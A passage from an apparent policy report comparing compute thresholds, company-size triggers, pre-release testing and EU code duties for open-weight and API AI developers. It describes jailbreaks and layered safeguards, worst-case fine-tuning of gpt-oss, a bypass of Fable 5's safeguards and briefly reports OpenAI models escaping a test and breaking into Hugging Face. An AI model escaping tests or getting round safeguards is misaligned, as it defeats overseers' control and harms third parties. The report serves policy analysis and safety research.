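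The omission matters most for distillation. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate 1 trillion tokens and trains a dense 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the small model takes about 5 × 10^22. Under the EU's approach, both figures count, and their sum is less than a tenth of the threshold. Under a narrow reading of California's list, only the second figure counts. Neither law requires the developer to add the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the teacher, although much of the small model's ability comes from that training.

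A legislator who wanted to count the compute used to train teacher models would have to decide which teachers to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that developers count all the compute used for a project, except what went into creating open resources that already existed. A company would then count the compute for a private teacher it trained itself, but not for a published model it used as a teacher. The exclusion is practical, since a start-up can't reasonably be held responsible for Meta's compute. But it would also give developers who build on open weights an advantage unrelated to how dangerous the resulting model is.

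Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, and about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a sparse one. The rule still treats the two designs alike, because fine-tuning a sparse model also takes less compute. In both cases the modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

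Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that amount, so the rule exempts the thousands of small companies that adapt open-weight models, as the Commission intended. It also exempts anyone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards, because that takes very little computation.

California sets no such fraction. *CA SB53*, as enacted, counts the compute used for later modifications toward the same total as the original training run. Read literally, this could make a small company a frontier developer if it fine-tunes someone else's model that is already above the 10^26 threshold. The revenue test would still exempt the company from most of the duties.

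Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a law would have to settle, such as whether to count compute that a developer spends repeating work after a failed training run, or trying a technique that adds nothing to the model. If models one day keep learning while people use them, the line between training and use will blur. States could answer these questions differently, so that a model counts as frontier in one and not in another. Developers would have a reason to arrange their accounts to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would need audits to stop them. *Practical Principles* also warns that guidelines that count only one complete run and ignore discarded branches let developers leave out much of their work.

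### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

Until December 2026, this debate relied on outsiders' estimates for the leading closed models, since developers kept their training compute secret. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, links to the posts and notes McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

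Most new Claude models are therefore not frontier models under California or New York law. Anthropic can still be a large frontier developer because of a bigger model, in which case company-wide duties apply to it. But when it releases a smaller model, however capable, it does not have to produce the reports required for a frontier model release.

McCandlish drew a similar conclusion. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI's own role in research to speed it up. He said Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 for models from large developers since June 2026. Because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, he expected the lower threshold to bring in more of Anthropic's models than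 of most other companies' models. Critics still suspect that the lower threshold would benefit Anthropic.

The investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, is the most prominent of those critics. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and warned that a draft federal bill using that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he said the threshold was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models.

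The two men's figures differ by a factor of ten or more, but they cover different sets of models. McCandlish was referring to most Claude models, so a few could be much larger. Vladimir Nesov, who uses public information to estimate the compute used in training runs, argued in the LessWrong thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting McCandlish's statement. He assumed 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and guessed that the company's next big model, due to start training in January 2027, would use about 1.5 × 10^27.

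If those guesses are right, 10^27 fits the next generation better than the models already on sale. It may also fit other companies' largest models, which McCandlish's statement does not cover. So Sacks's number could be roughly right for the biggest training runs and still be a poor guide to where to set the threshold, since models trained with less than a tenth of that compute have advanced the state of the art.

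Before the disclosure, Nesov estimated the training compute of one generation of Claude Opus models at 3 × 10^26, but afterwards he considered a figure a quarter as large. Estimates from hardware depend on how much of the chips' capacity the company used and on the number format, and the company can keep both secret. Outsiders therefore can't verify who a compute threshold covers unless developers have to report their totals.

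### An early filter and a weak proxy

A compute threshold can be useful even if compute is only a rough measure of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using thresholds as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, with other tests determining what the developer must then do. A developer can work out its compute before training starts, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Compute is also easy to calculate. And because large training runs are expensive, the filter exempts the universities and small companies that could least afford to comply.

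Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for compute thresholds to rely on it. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which in 2024 outperformed Falcon 180B, a far larger open-weight model from 2023. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker concluded that thresholds in their existing form were unlikely to reduce risk.

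Events since then have mostly supported Hooker's point about the proxy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models also do better when they have longer to think, and this extra computation is not training compute, so a user can raise a model's ability without bringing it closer to the threshold.

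As algorithms improve, developers also need less compute to reach a given level of performance, so equally capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. The 10^26 figure entered US policy in October 2023, in an executive order that President Trump later revoked. If the halving had continued at that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 4 × 10^24, less than half of the EU's threshold. The estimate covers pretraining over an earlier period, so the exact number is unreliable, but the direction agrees with McCandlish's account.

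Rising budgets have the opposite effect. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford training runs above a fixed threshold, and the law begins to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. The same threshold can be too high to catch efficient developers and too low to exclude those that spend more to train less advanced models. Raising it eases the second problem but worsens the first, and lowering it does the reverse.

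Heim and Koessler's practical argument has held up better. Nobody has found another property that developers can calculate before training and that predicts a model's danger more reliably than compute. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, also has limits. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds, concede that no better technical proxy exists. They reject a trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities because it would give developers a reason not to look for them. That objection applies when the trigger relies on developers' own tests, but it is weaker when a government does the testing.

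McCandlish cited a case from that summer as evidence that 10^26 was too high. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish thinks the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on a compute threshold. In a summary of AB 1, Bauer-Kahan instead emphasises that it is unclear whether the attack met the threshold for reporting an incident. If the definition of an incident was also at fault, lowering the compute threshold would not have been enough, which is presumably why AB 1 changes both.

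### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that make the most advanced models instead of sorting models. Their rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the past year or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say legislators could count only spending on compute. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

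They take the regulation of banks and insurers as their example. Regulators can examine one drug at a time because a drug changes little after its approval. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight, so the law supervises the bank itself. They think AI developers are more like banks. A regulator that watches only models would miss a company that fails to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies or to vet staff who could sabotage its safety systems.

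A compute threshold could also miss danger that arises from a combination of models. Dozens of small models working together may be as capable as one large model, even if each is below the threshold. Or a company might have a very capable model that contains no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model that does. Neither is especially dangerous alone. A company-level rule can require the company to consider what its models could do together.

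A spending trigger has a clear advantage over a compute threshold in its effect on the choice of architecture. It covers every model from a company above $1 billion, so the company gains nothing legally by switching from a dense design to a sparse one or from pretraining to distillation. The law also needs no rule for synthetic data or failed runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a trigger to need fewer updates because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do.

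A company-size test can miss a small, efficient developer altogether. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at less than $6 million. That excludes earlier research, staff and chip purchases, so its total spending was certainly much higher, but one strong model can still cost far less than $1 billion. A start-up that distilled a dangerous model from a published one could spend even less. *Entity-Based Regulation* counts exempting smaller companies as a benefit, because it reduces the burden on start-ups and saves scarce regulatory staff for the biggest risks. This holds only as long as building a dangerous model takes a big budget, and the efficiency gains that undermine compute thresholds also undermine that assumption. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* judged general tests of a developer's size undesirable for AI as it stood in 2025, and preferred training compute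 combined with other measures.

The choice between a revenue test and a spending test also affects open-weight developers. A laboratory that gives its weights away may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research and earn very little. Under SB 53's $500 million revenue test, it counts as a small company unless an affiliate's sales put it over the threshold, as advertising sales do for Meta. An API provider with the same costs is more likely to pass the threshold because it sells access to its models. A spending test would treat the two alike, and it would also cover a well-funded laboratory that has not yet released a product.

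### How combined triggers behave

A law can require a developer to meet both a compute test and a size test, or it can accept either. The difference shows in who is covered:

| Developer | Compute test alone | Size test alone | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, model above the line | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large company, efficient model below the line | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
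| Small company, model above the line | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small company, efficient model below the line | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute threshold and the company-size test. This protects small companies most reliably, but the law misses efficient models from large companies as well as high-compute models from small ones. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the gap for large companies' efficient models is already wide.

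Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 while keeping a size test would cover many more of a large company's models without changing which small companies are covered. Much of Sacks's objection therefore depends on whether the size test is kept. A threshold of 10^25 alone would cover a start-up that spent $16 million on one run. If there were also a revenue test of $500 million, the same start-up would have to grow a great deal before the main duties applied. Sacks's word "eventually" is fair in that a fixed dollar figure will cover more companies as the industry grows.

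AB 1 falls between the two. Some of its requirements would apply to every frontier developer, so the start-up with the $16 million run would have to meet those. The strongest requirements would apply only to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on frontier research. At the present compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, this spending test would change little, because a single run of that size costs about $160 million at DeepSeek's prices, and almost any developer that trained such a model within one year would exceed $100 million. If the compute threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the spending test would separate a start-up with one good model from a company with a large research programme.

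None of these combinations covers a small company with an efficient model. The EU can designate such a model if officials learn about it in time. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, recommended baseline standards for all AI developers. These would apply to the small company without any trigger, but also to every harmless start-up of the same size.

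## Whom do tests before release burden most?

Testing a model's capabilities directly, such as its hacking ability, avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which misses capable models that took little computation to train. But officials still have to decide what to test, because an API provider sells a service with filters and monitoring and can ban customers, while a publisher of weights gives away a file that other people can change.

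### From a finished model to a release decision

Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so a test that takes weeks usually covers an earlier version than the one released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a nearly final version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. An API provider must also say which safeguards the tested version has, because it can build several products on the same weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

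The developer then gives the testers access. Before release, a publisher's weights are as private as an API provider's, so both kinds of developer can host the model and let testers send it requests. Deeper tests need a copy without safeguards, or permission to modify the model. An API provider has more reason to hesitate to grant either, since its business depends on keeping the weights secret. But a leak would also matter to a publisher if the tests would have shown that the weights should stay private.

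Measuring dangerous capabilities takes much the same work for both kinds of developer. Testers might ask the model to break into a simulated network or find mistakes in a laboratory procedure, then compare its results with those of human experts. Most biology tasks are harmless substitutes for dangerous work, so a high score doesn't prove that the model could help someone cause a disaster, but a very low score is good evidence that it lacks a necessary skill.

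Tests of safeguards burden API models and downloadable models differently. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for an API model. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers (small AI systems that sort text) check its answers as it writes them. A larger model can pause a suspicious answer and review the conversation, and repeated warnings can lead to a review of the whole account. An attacker has to get past all of these layers without losing access. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filters or any monitoring. Testers therefore have to judge a downloadable model by what it could do after a capable attacker has modified it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same position.

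After seeing the test results, an API provider can limit the release by admitting only a few customers, blocking one kind of request or keeping the strongest version for selected partners. A publisher of open weights can offer its model through an API first, but it loses control once it releases the weights, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

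Updates give the advantage to developers who publish their weights. API providers change their models and filters often, and each change can make an old test result misleading. A rule that required fresh approval for every change would delay repairs, as federal validation did for OpenSSL. Published weights stay fixed, so a test result remains tied to one exact file, which any outsider can study and another team can use to repeat the experiment years later. A researcher who tests a model through an API often can't tell whether the provider has changed it since the last test. But outsiders' findings on published weights come too late to stop a release, and attackers may later find better ways to modify the same file.

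### One capability level, two decisions

OpenAI has considered the same level of capability manageable in a hosted product but a reason for concern in a downloadable one. Its internal risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which runs on its own servers, as High in biology and released it. For gpt-oss, which users can download, OpenAI asked whether attackers could bring the model up to High by modifying it, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

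This difference is reasonable if the safeguards around the hosted product work. But Özcan and colleagues note that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic goes further in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests.

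An API provider's main advantage is that it can detect a jailbreak and fix the weakness. A test of its safeguards should therefore measure how quickly it detects and responds to attacks, as well as how many it blocks during the test. The result also holds only while the weights stay secret, because a stolen model becomes an open-weight model that nobody has tested as one.

### OpenAI's test of the worst case

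Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and did not release the modified version.

The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss also did not reach High in biology or hacking. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

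OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to release it, but it used its best methods, which makes the test harder to dismiss. Wallace and colleagues also did not modify the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over those models. The larger uncertainty is how long the result will hold, because the test measured what an attacker could do in 2025, and the weights will still be available to attackers with newer techniques and larger budgets.

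OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. It found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The comparison makes sense because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if regulators made it a rule, it would burden the first developer to publish a model at a new level of capability and let later ones through. It could also allow danger to build up in small steps. If each release scored 3 points more than the last and regulators accepted 3 points as marginal, ten releases would add 30 points without any of them failing.

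### Taking the knowledge out before training

A publisher could do better in a worst-case test if its model had never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter let through documents that contained few or no terms from a list, which were more than 90 per cent of the total. In the full version, a small classifier then decided which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation for training.

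The filtered models knew little about the dangerous topics and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. Teaching them the missing material had limited success, even after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training had withstood less than a tenth as much of this further training.

These models were small. Each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train by the 6ND formula, less than one four-hundredth of the EU threshold. The 300 million tokens were also only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion in each model's training data, so the wealthy attacker in OpenAI's study could have continued for much longer. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues added other defences that helped with this, but none of their defences withstood an attack that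 combined several methods.

OpenAI tried a milder version when it trained gpt-oss, using about half as much text from several biology datasets. It found no clear drop in the model's biology scores, possibly because half the material is still enough to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove nearly all of it.

As of 2026, publishers do not yet have a dependable alternative. Some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model in a way that attackers can't undo. The Singapore Consensus, citing tests from 2025, reports that the best such methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that they often hide the knowledge instead of removing it. It also describes research into safeguards with mathematical guarantees, which nobody has yet demonstrated in a frontier-sized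 model. Large developers have begun to use some of these techniques in releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but how well the techniques work against real attackers remains uncertain.

A failed test can be much more expensive for a developer that publishes its model's weights than for one that offers the model through an API. If the model learned the dangerous material in pretraining, the publisher may have to filter the data and train again, which costs about $16 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP. An API provider with the same model can add a classifier instead. Filtering probably helps least with hacking, the subject of the US government's tests, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as repairing one.

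### A federal test with an unpublished text

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework around it. A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model counts as covered. The developer also works with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive a covered model after the government has had access for up to 30 days. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

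A draft from May allowed 90 days for the review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). But the 30 days run only until the model goes to trusted partners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners can have the model before the public does. So the full wait could be much longer than a month.

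The administration finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the policy.

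In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the text, according to Stan. It was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as unknown to outsiders. Outsiders also don't know what score makes a model "covered". A large developer that attended the briefings may know more, but a smaller one can't estimate during training whether its model will qualify, whereas it could with a compute threshold.

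### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

The government made its best-known interventions before the framework was ready. In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let the model identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It warned that if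 every developer had to withdraw models over such a narrow weakness, new releases would essentially stop.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

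OpenAI had planned a full launch of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead began on 26 June with a small group of customers, whom the administration approved case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI objected to this kind of process as a long-term default. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank argues that the order's voluntary wording means little after what happened to Anthropic.

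Anthropic's control over access made the withdrawal possible and also let the company offer in return a repair that CAISI could check. The publisher of an open-weight model could not have repaired copies that people had already downloaded. A government worried about such a model therefore has a strong reason to intervene before publication, when it has less evidence.

### What waiting costs

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI's limited launch lasted 12 days. Both companies could keep selling older models, and OpenAI also had its preview customers. A start-up with one product and yearly costs of $12 million would spend $1 million during a 30-day review, or $3 million during the 90 days in the May draft, with nothing new to sell. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider allowing for the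 30 days in their release plans. A large company can do this more easily because it usually has several models in preparation.

A publisher of weights earns nothing directly from downloads, so it loses fewer immediate sales during a review. It may still lose most of the attention it hoped for if a rival publishes a better open model in that time. A limited preview is also riskier if partners need the weights themselves, because any partner could leak them.

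Not knowing the standard may burden developers more than the delay does. On the day GPT-5.6 was announced, the think tank FAI complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Even extensive testing with the government's participation had not protected Anthropic from a withdrawal three days after launch.

An API provider can handle some of this uncertainty by releasing cautiously and changing its safeguards if officials object. A publisher of open weights can't, so an unclear standard gives it a stronger reason to delay release or keep the weights private. The reported exemption spares publishers this choice under the federal framework for now, but they would face it under any test that covered open weights.

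### Who does the testing, and who pays

A 30-day limit helps developers only if the government has enough staff to finish the tests in time. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and that the order contained no plan for staffing the tests. The order also did not specify what would happen if the tests took longer than 30 days. Formally, the developer could release the model anyway, but few developers would risk it after the directive to Anthropic.

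Outside testers have limited time too. SecureBio finished its comparison for the gpt-oss study before two of the rival open models came out, so the results did not include them. If evaluators are scarce, regulators may test the largest developers' models first, because they reach the most people, and make smaller developers wait. Large developers can also make the evaluators' work easier. After Fable's return, Anthropic promised technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and significant computing power for their research.

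Testing safeguards is expensive. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older chip, for automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for a newer chip, this would cost about $1.4 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI but nearly a tenth of what a start-up would pay for a 10^25 FLOP training run. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams.

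A publisher of model weights has no account monitoring to test and doesn't need to retest when somebody else adds a filter. But a convincing worst-case test takes expertise and computing power close to an attacker's, and few publishers have OpenAI's resources. A small laboratory that attacked its own model with weaker methods would get a reassuring result only because those methods were weak. A government laboratory could run the tests for small publishers, which would be fairer and more informative than leaving them to test their own models, provided it had the staff.

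### When the test fits only one kind of product

Regulators can favour one form of access by testing models in only one condition. In a hypothetical test, testers give three models 100 dangerous tasks each, and a model fails if it completes more than 25. The testers could examine each model as its developer ships it, with its safeguards removed, or as a determined outsider could use it.

| Model | As shipped | Safeguards removed | In a determined outsider's hands |
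|---|---|---|---|
| API model with strong filters | 3 | 80 | 10 |
| Open-weight model trained to refuse | 3 | 80 | 80 |
| Open-weight model with filtered training data, also trained to refuse | 3 | 15 | 20 |

A test of the product as shipped would pass all three models, including the open-weight model whose refusals an attacker could remove. A test without safeguards would fail the API model even though its filters stop most attacks. Only the last column separates the models by the danger they pose after release. The filtered model's score rises from 15 to 20 in that column because an outsider can supply some of the knowledge it lacks.

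The federal benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model that gave dangerous help in biology but was poor at hacking would not be covered, however its developer distributed it. Officials may or may not give credit for safeguards when they set the threshold. If they don't, they could still credit a covered API model's safeguards later, when they decide who may use it.

Testing what an outsider could do is the fairest of these methods, but its results are the least certain because they depend on assumptions about the attacker's skill, money and time and, for an API model, about how likely the weights are to be stolen. Assuming strong attackers would make it hard to publish any capable model, while assuming weak ones could let through a model that someone later makes much more dangerous.

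## What do rules about internal process demand of open-weight and API developers?

A regulator that can't settle on one fair test can instead make each developer choose its own tests, justify the choice and act on the results. The EU has taken this approach furthest. The Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains ten commitments for developers of models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Releasing a model's weights under a free licence exempts its developer from some of the Act's other duties, but not from those the chapter covers.

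According to the European Commission, a developer that doesn't sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, expected such developers to face closer scrutiny, which would make signing the code the practical route for most.

### The duties and whom they burden

The main duties, as they stand in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, affect developers differently:

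| Duty | What a signatory must do | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Define measurable levels of risk and the safeguards for each, and review them yearly | Close to equal, since a company with one model has less to describe |
| Risk analysis | Test the model for at least four risks, usually with outside evaluators | Heavier for small developers |
| Safety mitigations | Use safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning | Easier for API providers |
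| Security | Protect unreleased weights from theft | Heavier for API providers |
| Monitoring | Gather information about the model's use and abilities after release | Partly ill-suited to published weights |
| Incident reports | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Ill-suited to published weights |
| Named responsibility | Give specific people the job of managing risk | Heavier for small developers |

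Every signatory must study four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must be at least as good as the likely attackers at getting the most out of the model. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and evaluators with a doctorate or about three years of relevant work. A team of six such evaluators would be a much larger share of the staff at a company of 60 than at one of 6,000.

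Outside evaluators add to the cost. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich pointed out that the AI Act itself does not require them and asked where enough qualified, independent experts would come from (Heidrich (2025), in *The EU’s AI Act pushes transparency but could overwhelm developers with paperwork*). The chapter partly addresses this concern by letting a developer that searches early and finds nobody suitable go ahead without one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

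### Safeguards that depend on hosting

Signatories must use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks, and consider how they distribute the model. An API provider can refuse to offer fine-tuning or check what its customers train the model on, but a publisher of weights can do neither.

The chapter gives eight examples of safeguards, and an API provider can use nearly all of them. A developer that publishes its weights can filter the training data, train the model to refuse, give safety tools to other companies, or delay the release. If the model would otherwise be dangerous, data filtering is the main option, but so far the only evidence that it works comes from O'Brien and colleagues' small models.

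A model with little dangerous ability doesn't need strong safeguards, however its developer distributes it. Under the chapter's central rule, a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. That judgement must include a safety margin in case the model turns out to be more capable than expected or people get round its safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't fix copies that others have downloaded, so it needs a wider margin than an API provider with the same model.

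### Protecting weights until publication

Commitment 6 of the code requires signatories to protect a model's parameters, or weights, against theft and unauthorised release. This duty applies to a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can already download.

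Defences must be able to stop about ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no inside access. They must also cover insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out. The listed measures include encryption, background checks on staff and a register of every device that holds the weights. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but has to explain why.

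This duty weighs most on API providers, who must keep up the defences for as long as they keep the weights. A developer that publishes its weights needs the defences only until release, but it does need them until then, because a leak would take away its choice not to publish.

The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is weaker than a free one. It also makes one company's duties depend on another's releases. When a rival publishes a stronger model, a small API provider no longer has to meet the code's security requirements, although it will probably keep protecting its trade secrets. However, the chapter does not define "inferior". A secret model could be worse than an open rival at most tasks but better at hacking. If its developer compared only average scores, it could claim the exemption and leave a model with a dangerous skill unprotected.

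### What developers can see after release

A signatory that runs products built on its own model must monitor the model in those products. A publisher that doesn't host its model has no users to observe, so it has to rely on the chapter's other suggestions, such as watching public forums, software repositories and known malware. These sources reveal far less than a provider's own records.

Publishing a model's weights makes another monitoring duty easier to meet. Signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including any written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Letting people download the weights counts as access, so a developer that has released its model has already done most of the work needed to comply. An API provider has to set up special accounts or equipment.

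Incident deadlines are the same for all developers. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline starts when the developer learns that its model played a part. An API provider can often discover this in its logs, whereas an open-weight publisher may read about it months later or never find out. The publisher's legal burden is therefore lighter, and the regulator learns less. The developer must also trace the cause, including the inputs that led to the harm, but a publisher will rarely have those inputs. The chapter requires only what signatories can supply "to the best of their knowledge".

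Rules about model changes demand more of API providers than of open-weight developers. If a provider deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier case that the risks are acceptable, it must reassess them and update its report before offering the new version. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless their abilities and uses have stayed the same or a stronger model is about to replace them. An open-weight developer can skip the six-monthly update more often because its weights don't change after release.

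### California's argument over shutdown

If the risks of a released model become unacceptable, the code requires a signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". A similar duty had already caused a dispute in California in 2024, when publishers of open weights read early versions of SB 1047 as requiring them to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model. That would in effect have banned them from publishing the weights of such a model.

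In mid-2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, responded to this objection by narrowing the duty to copies that the developer controls. Opposition continued, though some of it no longer matched the amended text. In August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that might disappear.

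The publishers had a better argument about liability. The bill still required developers to take reasonable care that models derived from theirs did not cause or enable catastrophic harm, and lightly fine-tuned copies counted as derived models. A publisher could therefore have been liable for harm done with a copy it could not shut down. Wiener's amendment made the shutdown duty possible to meet but did not remove this risk, and Newsom vetoed the bill before any court could rule on the extent of the liability.

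### Allowances for safer models and smaller companies

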